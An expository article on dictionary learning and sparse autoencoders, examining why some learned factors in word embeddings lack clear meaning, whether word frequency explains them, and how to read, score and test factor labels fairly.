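# Learned factors without a clear meaning, and whether word frequency explains them

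## What a learned factor is and when it counts as unclear

Dictionary learning describes each vector in a large set as a weighted sum of a few directions, called factors, drawn from a set that all the vectors share. In language research, the vectors are a model's representations of words. Most factors have an obvious theme, such as words about hospitals or the names of countries. A minority have no theme that anyone can find. The words on which such a factor is strongest look like a random draw from the vocabulary, or have nothing in common except that they are rare.

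Word frequency, or how often a word occurs in a body of text, is an obvious possible explanation for these factors. A factor that only separates rare words from common ones may reflect how the dictionary was trained rather than anything about language. But discarding a factor loses information if it has a meaning that the reader missed. The question goes back to a short paragraph in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019). They learned 1,000 factors from word vectors and could not name somewhat under a tenth of them. They suspected that their way of sampling words had caused some of these unclear factors, but did not check.

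### Word vectors and word counts

A word vector, or embedding, is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word. Zhang and colleagues took most of their examples from GloVe, a set of vectors introduced by Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning in 2014. GloVe starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of text. Training then adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two (multiply the matching entries and add the results) is close to the logarithm of the words' probability of co-occurrence. Stanford NLP, which distributes the vectors, illustrates this with *ice* and *steam*. Both words often occur near *water* and seldom near *fashion*, but *solid* occurs more with *ice* and *gas* more with *steam*, and the ratio of those probabilities partly captures the difference between the two substances. Because the logarithm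 of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, GloVe represents this contrast as a difference between vectors.

Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. For example, the nearest neighbours of *frog* include *toad* and *litoria*, a genus of tree frogs. But a single number in a vector, such as entry 117 of 300, usually has no meaning that a person could state, which is why people look for factors.

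A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of a word in running text. (Language models also call their word pieces tokens.) Stanford NLP offers a set of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors that covers 1.9 million types and was trained on 42 billion tokens of web text from the Common Crawl archive, converted to lowercase. Zhang and colleagues probably used this set, since they say their corpus ignores case.

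Tokens are spread very unevenly over types. This pattern is called Zipf's law, although Linders and Louwerse (2022) point out in *Zipf's law revisited* that Estoup reported it earlier. When types are ranked from most to least frequent, the frequency of the type at rank r is roughly proportional to 1/r^a, with the exponent a close to 1. The second word therefore occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Exponents for real language mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.5. In an idealised vocabulary of 1.9 million types with an exponent of exactly 1, the 1,000 most frequent types supply about half of all tokens, while the rarer half of the vocabulary supplies under 5 per cent.

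Zipf's law is an approximation. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, found systematic departures from it even among the hundred most frequent words of an American English corpus, and a good deal of scatter among rare words, which each occur only a handful of times. The scatter is the bigger problem for studying factors, because the label "rare word" is least precise where it seems most needed.

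### Writing a vector as a sum of factors

The equation behind dictionary learning is short:

x = Φα + ε

Here x is one word vector. Φ is the dictionary, a table with 300 rows in which each column is a factor. Zhang and colleagues' version has 1,000 columns. The list α holds one activation per factor, and ε is the small remainder that the factors don't explain. No activation may be negative, so a factor can only be added to a word vector, though the numbers inside a factor can have either sign. Most activations must also be zero, which is what "sparse" means.

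Without the demand for zeros the problem would have no single answer, because 1,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space can generally reproduce the same vector in endlessly many ways. Zhang and colleagues enforce sparsity by putting a price on activation. For each word the procedure looks for the α that minimises

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + α₁₀₀₀)

The left part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right part adds a penalty of λ for every unit of activation, where λ is 0.5. If a factor has length 1 and the other factors' activations are held fixed, its best activation is its overlap with what the others leave unexplained, minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The word vectors have an average length of about 7.2, so an overlap of 0.5 is a fairly low threshold, and a weak activation means that the overlap is only slightly above it.

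Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, write the vector for *apple* as a sum of 0.22 "mobile&IT", 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism", 0.09 "dessert" and 0.42 "other". This sum splits the senses of an ambiguous word into separate factors. The largest share, however, belongs to "other", the part nobody named.

Placing all the word vectors side by side gives a table X, and the same equation becomes X ≈ ΦA. Each column of A lists the factors that make up one word, and each row lists one factor's activations across the whole vocabulary. You can interpret a factor by looking at the words with the highest activations in its row.

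The current form of this idea is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers apply to the internal vectors of language models. These vectors differ from one occurrence of a word to the next. Yun and colleagues had already fitted the 2019 equation to such vectors from the model BERT, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe their own approach as similar. An SAE computes a vector's activations by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, adding a learned offset and setting negative results to zero. This fixed calculation replaces the separate search for each vector's activations. A second matrix, whose columns are the factors, rebuilds the vector, and training again minimises squared error plus a penalty on activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, preferred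 this method to the older iterative solvers because it copes with very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger solver might recover structure that the language model cannot use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million factors on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. *Latent Terms* (2026) counts SAEs among the common tools for interpreting language models. In this literature a factor is usually called a "latent" or "feature".

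### Word frequency and activation density

Papers on factors use "frequency" both for word frequency, which is how common a word is, and for activation density, which is the share of words or tokens on which a factor's activation is above zero. Confusing the two can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense when its "activation frequency", meaning its density, exceeds 0.1. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the same phrase for the fraction of token positions on which a feature is active, and reports averages of 0.18 and 0.44 per cent for two groups of features, so a latent above 10 per cent is very unusual. It also measures how varied the words are on which a feature is active, which is necessary because density alone does not show whether those words are common or rare, many or few.

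A factor can be very dense and have nothing to do with word frequency. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent in the language model GPT-2 small that is active on roughly 40 per cent of tokens and grows stronger further into the text. Another, active on about 30 per cent, marks the first position. Both depend on a token's position, not on which word it is. Cunningham and colleagues found factors that are each active on only one vocabulary item, such as the period or the word *the*, but those items are among the most frequent in English.

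Zhang and colleagues describe factors active on more than 10 per cent of the vocabulary, which is a share of types, whereas Sun and colleagues' 10 per cent threshold is a share of tokens. In the idealised vocabulary above, a factor active on the rarest tenth of types would be active on about 0.7 per cent of tokens, and a factor active on the most frequent tenth would be active on about 85 per cent. Both have a density of 10 per cent by the 2019 measure, but only the second would count as dense by the 2025 measure. With a model like BERT or GPT-2 the conversion is even less exact, since a factor may be active on some occurrences of a word and not on others. The dense factors described in the two literatures may well be related, but the matching 10 per cent figure is not evidence that they are.

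### The 2019 experiment

Zhang and colleagues found the existing ways of looking inside word vectors limited. A list of nearest neighbours reduces the relation between two words to one number. The mapping method t-SNE projects the vectors onto a plane and often distorts their linear structure. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, shows nothing interpretable on the full vocabulary. It reveals relations such as country and capital only after a person has picked out suitable word pairs, a step that dictionary learning does not need.

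Training alternates between finding activations and updating the dictionary. With the dictionary fixed, a fast iterative solver named FISTA finds the activations for a minibatch of 100 word vectors in at most 500 steps. With those activations fixed, the procedure moves the dictionary one step towards a smaller squared error, keeping each factor's length at or below 1. They tried values of λ between 0.3 and 1 before choosing 0.5, and ran 200,000 rounds, which took two to three hours on a single graphics card. They report qualitatively similar results with other dictionary settings, and with fastText and two variants of word2vec in place of GloVe.

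Each minibatch contained 100 words, sampled in proportion to their frequency in the corpus. Over 200,000 rounds, that makes 20 million draws. If the vocabulary followed Zipf's law exactly, the most common word would be drawn more than a million times and the word at rank one million about once.

Most of the resulting factors are easy to name. Factor 59 has *hospital*, *medical*, *physician*, *nurse*, *doctor*, *psychiatric*, *clinic*, *ambulance* and *pediatric* among its top words, and Zhang and colleagues labelled it "medical". They labelled factor 337 "superlative" because it has *strongest*, *funniest*, *largest*, *wettest*, *scariest* and about 65 similar words. Its list also includes *most* and *worst*, which supports the label. GloVe treats each word as an indivisible unit and has no access to spelling, so the factor must reflect how people use superlatives. The labels are based on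 words that are both strongly active and frequent, which affects the labelling of rare-word factors.

The evidence for the clear factors goes beyond word lists. Adding four times the "superlative" factor to the vector for *good* gives a point whose nearest word is *best*, and adding the "vehicle" factor to *hospital* in the same way gives *ambulance*. Zhang and colleagues also used groups of related factors to filter answers to analogy questions of the form "king is to queen as man is to what". This raised GloVe's overall score from 72.7 to 78.0 per cent, though scores in a few categories fell. These results make it hard to dismiss the clear factors as patterns a hopeful reader sees in noise. They provide little evidence about the other factors, because all the reported manipulations used factors that already had names.

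Some odd activations have ordinary explanations. The word *so* has a strong component from a factor whose top words are German (*doch*, *aber*, *schön*), presumably because the web text contains German, where *so* is also a word. The vector for *king* contains a "bedding" factor because of king-size mattresses. A check supports this explanation. The component is missing from GloVe vectors trained only on Wikipedia, where *king* occurs with the top "royal" words more than 30 times as often as with the top "bedding" words. In fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, *sing* scores abnormally high on a verb-tense factor because it contains the fragment *ing*. So a strange activation can come from the corpus or the embedding method rather than from a fault in the dictionary.

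### The factors they could not name

In a short paragraph headed "Unclear Factors", Zhang and colleagues put the share of factors they could not identify at less than about 10 per cent, or at most around a hundred of the 1,000. Some of these are active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, with low activations throughout. Others seem to group either frequent or rare words, regardless of meaning; their example is a factor whose top words are all rare. They do not say how many factors fit each description. They also print no word lists for these factors, so readers cannot judge whether someone else could have identified more of them.

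The penalty on activation suggests how a weak, widespread factor could arise. Suppose that many word vectors share a small component in the same direction. A factor pointing that way will exceed the threshold of 0.5 for many of them, but only slightly, so it will have many low activations and no theme among the highest ones. The shared component could be word frequency, some broad grammatical property, or an effect of how the vectors were produced.

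The rare-word and common-word kinds look more like frequency factors, whose activations follow word frequency more closely than any meaning. But this inference is uncertain, because frequency and meaning are not independent. Piantadosi reviews evidence from 17 languages that words for the same meanings tend to have related frequencies across languages. A factor with a clear meaning can therefore look like a frequency factor. The most frequent English words are largely articles, prepositions and pronouns, so a factor for function words would show up as a list of very common words, and one for obscure place names would show up as a list of rare words.

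A factor is unclear when inspection yields no common meaning or grammatical role, but the result depends on who inspects it, how many words they look at and how hard they try. Zhang and colleagues mention no second reader and no rule for when a name is good enough. Even a factor with a name may be poorly understood, because the name may not predict when the factor is active. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each factor and then predict the factor's activations on fresh text from that description alone. Of the first five factors in one dictionary, the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none. Factors that are never active are a separate matter, because there is nothing in them to interpret. About 65 per cent of the factors in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were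 inactive over a sample of ten million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues offer two conjectures about the unidentified factors. They "feel" that some have a meaning which more effort at summarising would bring out. They suggest that the rest might come from how words were sampled during optimisation, since frequent words "got more exposure than low frequency ones". Bricken and colleagues later found features that made no sense at first but became understandable on deeper inspection, which is consistent with the first conjecture. Yun and colleagues, who share two authors with the 2019 paper, weighted their training so that every word would contribute equally, which suggests that at least some of the group took the sampling worry seriously. Both conjectures are reasonable, but the 2019 paper tested neither. It includes no second, longer reading of the unclear factors and no comparison with a dictionary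 trained on evenly sampled words.

### An order for the checks

Someone who finds such a factor today has to do that testing, and the order makes a difference, because a mistake early on spoils what comes after. The cheapest explanation is an unfair reading, so the first thing to do is look at more words, and at words from the whole range of activations. If no single theme appears, there may be several. A polysemantic factor, one that responds to two or more unrelated meanings, can look like pure noise in a list of twenty words, and its average word frequency would say nothing useful about any of its parts. (An ambiguous word is no sign of this. *Queen* appears among the top words for "royal", "female" and "bedding", and all three factors are clear.)

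Measuring how closely the activations follow word frequency makes sense only after that. A close match would not establish the cause. The 2019 conjecture is too narrow, because the frequency effect could have been in the vectors before words were sampled for the dictionary. Stanford NLP reports long-range trends with word frequency in the GloVe vectors themselves and considers them "unlikely to have a linguistic origin". Telling the two sources apart requires changing either the sampling or the vectors while keeping the other fixed.

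Retraining from another random start takes more computation, and shows whether the factor recurs or was specific to one run. In a language model, a factor without a readable theme may also have a function inside the model, as Sun and colleagues argue for many dense latents, and only an intervention on the model can establish that. Correcting for frequency should come last, because an earlier correction might remove a function-word factor, or some other real meaning that happens to go with common or rare words, without anyone noticing.

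## Reading a factor fairly before calling it unclear

Someone who finds no theme in a factor has usually looked at one short list of words, and a list made by a different rule might have shown a theme. People and language models also often see themes in lists that have none. A fair reading therefore requires looking at more than one list and testing any label that results.

### Which words to read

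The simplest way to list a factor's words is to rank them by activation. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each word's activation by its frequency in the corpus and kept the top words that together made up 20 per cent of the factor's weighted total. This gave about 80 words for "national" and 130 for "mobile&IT".

A made-up factor shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose that fifty rare words each have an activation of 2.0 and occur 0.01 times per million words of text. Each contributes 2.0 × 0.01 = 0.02 to the weighted total, so together they contribute 1. One common word has an activation of 0.2 but occurs 1,000 times per million, so it contributes 200, or 99.5 per cent of the total of 201. If we rank words by weighted activation and stop once the list covers 20 per cent of the total, the list contains only the common word. If we rank them by plain activation, the common word comes fifty-first,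 and someone reading the top twenty will miss it.

Both lists are accurate. The plain list shows that the factor is strongest on rare words, and the weighted list shows that nearly all its activity in running text falls on the common one. A reader who saw only one list would either call it a rare-word factor or name it after a single word, depending on the list.

Real cases can be just as lopsided, because word frequencies vary far more than activations do. The word *the* occurs roughly 50,000 times per million words of English text, so an activation of 0.01 on *the* outweighs an activation of 2.0 on a word that occurs 200 times per million.

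Zhang and colleagues may not have ranked words by the weighted figure. Their "national" list begins with *croatian*, followed by *american*, which cannot be the order of weighted activation. Their "superlative" list includes both *catchiest* and *most*, but *most* is so much more common that it would normally account for the 20 per cent long before the ranking reached *catchiest*. They may instead have gone down the plain ranking and stopped once the words supplied 20 per cent of the weighted total. For the made-up factor, that procedure keeps all fifty rare words and adds the common one at the end. It would also explain how they noticed a factor whose top words are all rare. Anyone who reuses the rule should state which version they mean.

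Another option is to list only words that meet a minimum frequency. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) uses a minimum of 100 occurrences in its corpus. This removes typing errors and one-off names without changing the order of the remaining words. But it would also remove the words that define a rare-word factor, so it is a poor choice when rare words are what needs explaining.

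When a factor seems unclear, it makes sense to read fifty or a hundred words in each list, plain and weighted. Unfamiliar words need looking up, since a name like *litoria* can be mistaken for noise.

### Below the top of the list

Even two long lists include very few of the words on which a broad factor is active. If a factor is active on a tenth of a vocabulary of 1.9 million types, the top hundred words are about 0.05 per cent of its active words. A simple remedy is to sort all the words with a positive activation by its size, divide the ranking into ten equal groups and draw ten words at random from each.

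A factor's theme often fades at lower activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measured interpretability in different parts of the activation range and found the higher tenths more interpretable. The top words alone therefore tend to make a factor look clearer than it is. The lower groups also matter when a factor seems unclear, because its top words may be a few oddities, with a recognisable theme only in the middle.

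It also helps to check related words that a label should exclude. Zhang and colleagues did this for their "profession" factor, which has large activations for *entertainer*, *poet* and *lawyer* but activations at or near zero for *entertain*, *poem* and *law*. The large activations alone would also fit a vaguer label such as "law and the arts", but the small ones rule it out.

### Testing the label

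Once a reader has a label in mind, someone else should check it. The classic method is word intrusion, which Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models (programs that sort the words of a text collection into themes). A participant sees five top words from a topic and a sixth that doesn't belong, in random order, and picks the odd one out. If the theme is real, most participants find the intruder, while a guess has a one in six chance of being right. Oyama and colleagues used word intrusion to rank 300 components of a set of word vectors and kept the 150 that scored best.

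This task can mislead when a factor is suspected of reflecting word frequency. If the top words are all rare and the intruder is common, participants can spot it by familiarity alone. Chang and colleagues chose intruders that were prominent in some other topic, so that nobody would reject them just for being rare. For a rare-word factor, that precaution makes the problem worse because it favors common intruders. The intruder should match the top words in frequency. If participants find it only when the frequencies differ, the factor probably has more to do with frequency than with meaning.

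A language model can take the human participant's place in an intruder test. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* applied such a test to SAE latents and found a correlation of 0.84 between human and language-model scores.

Automatic explanation, which Cunningham and colleagues used, also tests the label's wording, because a second model predicts the factor's activity from the description alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used up to 15 top passages to write the description and 100 passages to test it. The factor was active in 50 of the test passages, at varying strengths, and inactive in the other 50. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would score 0.5. Because the test includes weaker activations, a description that fits only the strongest examples scores lower.

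Other versions ask a different question of the second model:

- **Simulation** asks for the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- **Detection** asks which passages activate the factor.
- **Fuzzing** highlights certain tokens and asks whether they fit the description.

These scores are not interchangeable. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and only 0.50 with detection.

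The test passages must be new, because a description can fit the text it came from by luck. On new text, the score of such a description falls towards the chance level. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which labels single weights of a language model, calculates that a random rule would score at most 0.5 on its scale, and sets the threshold for calling a weight interpretable at 0.75.

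A good score for an explanation doesn't rule out that the factor simply tracks word frequency. The explanation "obscure surnames and technical terms" may predict a rare-word factor quite well, because randomly chosen passages where the factor is inactive contain mostly common words. Inactive examples with equally rare words would make the test harder and fairer.

### How much one score is worth

Label scores for individual factors are very noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when someone repeats the test, while a value near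 0 means that the first score doesn't predict the second.

When only the random choice of example passages changed, reliability was very low:

| Score | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Rewording the explanation affected simulation and detection much less, and their reliability stayed between 0.82 and 0.93. Averages over many latents were also fairly steady. Mean detection on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But someone with an unclear factor wants to judge that one factor from one score, which is less reliable.

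Averaging over repeated draws makes detection more reliable. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia-160M and about 40 on Apertus-8B to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers usually call good.

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. The software that built the tests highlighted more tokens in passages where the feature was inactive (3.6 on average) than in passages where it was active (1.9). Chen wrote a rule that only counts highlighted tokens and gave it the number used in the inactive passages. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

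The labels still have some value. When Chen removed the clue, one of the original scoring models scored almost the same, so it had probably not relied on the clue. Chen also ran a simulation test on passages without the positional clues found in the stored ones, once with each feature's own explanation and once with explanations shuffled between features. The commercial model Jev reached a mean correlation of 0.331 with the features' own explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.194 and 0.019.

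The shuffled test is easy to repeat for a single factor by scoring it with its own label and again with labels borrowed from several other factors. The difference between the factor's score with its own label and its scores with the borrowed ones measures the label better than the first score alone.

### Themes in random directions

A theme among a factor's top examples is weaker evidence of its meaning than it seems. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activate single neurons in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each set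 alone would have suggested a confident label.

They then ran a blind comparison with 624,712 sentences from four collections. Annotators saw sets of ten sentences: the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the same space, or ten drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the 25 sets from neurons, 82 per cent of the 33 sets from random directions and 14 per cent of the 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

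The result for random directions is the most troubling, since nobody trained those directions to represent anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster lies furthest out in each one. Some of the patterns were probably imaginary, since one annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per set and another recorded 1.6.

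These experiments used sentence vectors and directions that no dictionary had learned, so the percentages don't apply directly to a factor in GloVe. The geometry is probably similar, though, because neighbouring word vectors also tend to have related meanings. If so, even a random direction would often show some pattern. A few related words at the top of a list would then prove little, and a factor with no theme at all would be more unusual than it first appears.

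A reader can check this by mixing the top words of twenty random directions with those of the real factors, then labelling every list without knowing which is which. For a language model, the reader should also repeat the test on a second collection of text. Word vectors can't be run on new text, so the reader can use vectors trained on other text instead, as with the "bedding" component of *king*.

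Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some consistent directions. In 1.9 per cent of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four collections. These pairs most often involved very common words such as *can*, *is*, *are* and *was*, perhaps partly because common words give steadier counts. Even so, a list of dull function words is not enough reason to dismiss a factor.

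### Labels for models with random weights

The random directions ran through the vectors of a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the training as well. They took models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
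- the model as it stood before any training;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept;
- a control in which every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, so that no word had a consistent representation.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the explanations and took the tests, which were mainly fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, which agrees with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found between trained and random one-layer models.

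A model that has learned nothing can still have explainable latents. In all the randomised versions, a given word enters as the same vector every time, and random weights preserve much of that regularity. An SAE can therefore find latents that respond to one word, such as *small*, *papers* or *tasks*. A description of such a latent may be true, but its good score doesn't show that the latent reflects something the model learned.

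Some of the explanations were also worse than what a person would notice at a glance. One latent's top examples all contained the fragment *Stark*, in *Starkville*, *Stark Raving Solutions* and *Tony Stark*. The language model described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Another responded to the fragment *lat*, and its description covered common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives in various contexts. A fluent label can conceal a very simple factor. (Labels about word fragments are also more common among factors that fail to reappear after retraining, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.)

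Heap and colleagues found that token entropy, a measure of how widely a latent's activity spreads over different words, separated the trained model from the randomised ones better than the label score did. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more varied words generally had worse label scores. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, so a single description covered many different words. High entropy together with a high score is much better evidence of a learned meaning than a high score alone.

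For a different baseline, Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, each factor's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). This version's average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE of the same type.

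That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because this SAE still had considerable room to learn. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular meaningful one. A factor that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still turn far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the meaningful direction. A stricter version of the comparison set the part of the SAE that determines which text activates each factor to random values and froze it, training only the activation thresholds and output directions. Roughly 30 per cent of its factors still scored above 0.7, so a score of 0.7 for one puzzling factor is unremarkable.

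Some measures do pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which works with images, compared latents with concepts that people had already marked in the data. Its matching scores dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, while a widely used monosemanticity score changed little. The equivalent for words would be to compare a factor with a list compiled beforehand, such as superlatives, place names or prepositions.

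### A profile for each factor

These readings are easiest to compare across factors if every factor, clear or unclear, has the same short record.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Density | Share of word types on which the factor is active and, separately, share of tokens |
| Plain word list | Top 50 to 100 words by activation, plus ten from each tenth of the range |
| Weighted word list | Top 50 to 100 words by activation times frequency |
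| Token entropy | Spread of the factor's activity over words, with and without frequency weighting |
| Label score | Average over several draws of new text, with the score for borrowed labels beside it |

An unclear factor should get a label score too. A language model can describe a factor that a person has given up on, and if its description scores well above borrowed labels, that suggests the person missed something.

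Token entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is one word's share of the factor's activity and the sum runs over all words on which the factor is active. Definitions of "activity" differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts the positions in text where a feature is active, while Heap and colleagues add up activations over the top examples. For word vectors, which have one activation per word type, the share can come from activation alone or from activation times frequency.

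The made-up factor with fifty rare words and one common word shows why both entropies are useful. Its entropy from activation alone is about 5.7 bits, the same as if its activity were spread evenly over fifty words. With frequency weighting, the entropy is about 0.07 bits, close to that of a factor active on a single word. A gap that large suggests that the words at the top of the plain list account for almost none of the factor's activity in real text.

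## Telling a factor with several meanings from a factor with none

A fair reading may still leave a factor without a single theme. Such a factor may have no meaning, or it may mix several.

### Ambiguous words and mixed factors

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied how a single word vector can hold several senses by making ambiguous words artificially. They picked two random words, treated every occurrence of either as an occurrence of one new word, and computed a vector for it. The new vector lay very close to the plane through the two original vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. It was therefore roughly a weighted sum:

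v_new ≈ αv₁ + βv₂

Word 1 is the more frequent of the two. Its weight α stayed near 1, while the weight of the rarer word was about

β ≈ 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r

where r is the ratio of the two frequencies. Suppose that one word occurs 10,000 times and the other 1,000 times. Then r is 10 and β is 0.5, so the rarer word supplies only a eleventh of the occurrences but enters the sum at half weight. At a ratio of 50 its weight is about 0.15, and near 100 it reaches zero, where the formula stops being meaningful. Individual pairs scatter a good deal around this line (the correlation is 0.67).

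In a dictionary like that of Zhang and colleagues, a rare sense would disappear sooner, because an overlap must exceed 0.5 to count. Suppose the vector for one sense alone would overlap with its factor by 4. At a ratio of 10, the overlap is 2 and the activation is 1.5. At a ratio of 50, the overlap is 0.6 and the activation is 0.1, and beyond about 56 the activation is zero. These figures depend on GloVe vectors following the same formula, which Arora and colleagues measured on their own embedding method. They also recovered senses from GloVe, though less well.

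To recover the senses, they ran sparse coding, another name for dictionary learning, on about 60,000 word vectors. They used about 2,000 factors and allowed each word at most five. The five for *tie* have these nearest words:

- *trousers*, *blouse*, *waistcoat*
- *season*, *teams*, *winning*
- *scoreline*, *goalless*, *equaliser*
- *wires*, *cables*, *wiring*
- *operatic*, *soprano*, *mezzo*

The opera factor looks like an error, and Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two factors for a word are often wrong. They also discarded around 100 factors, about 5 per cent of the dictionary, that seemed meaningless because either many words used them or no words lay close to them. The discarded factors that many words used resemble the weak, widespread factors that Zhang and colleagues reported three years later.

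The word *tie* has several large entries in its column of the activation table A, but like *queen*, it is no evidence against any of its factors. A polysemantic factor is a row whose large entries belong to unrelated groups of words. A list that contains *trousers*, *blouse* and *tie* has one theme with or without *tie*, while a list that contains *trousers*, *blouse*, *soprano* and *mezzo* still has two themes after any ambiguous words are crossed out.

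### Too few factors

A dictionary can mix two meanings in one factor just because it has too few factors to separate them. Suppose medicine and law are perpendicular directions of length 1. Of ten words, four are purely medical, four purely legal, and two, such as *malpractice*, contain both directions in full. The dictionary has only one factor, and we ignore the activation penalty.

If the factor points along medicine, it rebuilds the medical words perfectly but misses the four legal words and the legal part of the two shared ones, for a total squared error of 6. If it points halfway between the two meanings, it rebuilds the shared words perfectly and leaves an error of 0.5 on each of the other eight, for a total of 4. The mixed factor has the lower error because the meanings sometimes occur together. Without the shared words, the two choices would tie at 4. A second factor would bring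 the error to zero without any mixing.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a real example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 factors, on vectors that two large embedding models produce for whole texts. One factor in a 4,096-factor dictionary was active on a list of mathematical transforms, a sentence about electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and a question about Autobots, the robots of the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate factors for the word *transform*, the idea of change, the film franchise, electrical transformers and sequences of geometric transformations. On the Autobots question, the franchise factor had an activation of 0.242, the electrical one 0.032 and the other three zero.

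The parts of the smaller dictionary's factor are at least loosely connected, as one would expect if mixing depends on which meanings occur together. But a reader who saw only the Autobots question and the Kafka sentence would probably have called the factor meaningless.

### The wrong number of active factors

A dictionary with enough factors can still mix meanings if too few of them may be active at once. Suppose medicine and law each have a factor, but only one may be active per word. On a word that contains both meanings, a pure law factor leaves an error of 1. If the law factor turns 30 degrees towards medicine, that error falls to 0.13, while the error on a purely legal word rises from 0 to 0.25. When the two kinds of word are equally common, the turned factor has the lower average error, even though it mixes law with medicine.

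Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this in simulations where they knew the true features. They used five perpendicular features, each active on 40 per cent of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An SAE that allowed two active factors on average found all five features exactly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active factors on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the factors for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those factors picked up a negative amount of it instead.

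Negative mixing is more worrying for someone reading word lists, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a factor for French poetry might acquire a nonsensical negative component for Harry Potter.

In a larger simulation, 11 of 50 features were active on average. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had 4.88 when each was limited to five active factors. So good reconstruction is not evidence that each factor represents a single feature.

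Too many active factors cause mixing for a different reason. Two factors that point along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can rebuild the pure direction (1, 0) exactly, with an activation of 0.625 each. If the dictionary can use both at once, learning the pure direction has no benefit. In the simulations, many factors were still correct when too many were active, whereas having too few active affected all of them.

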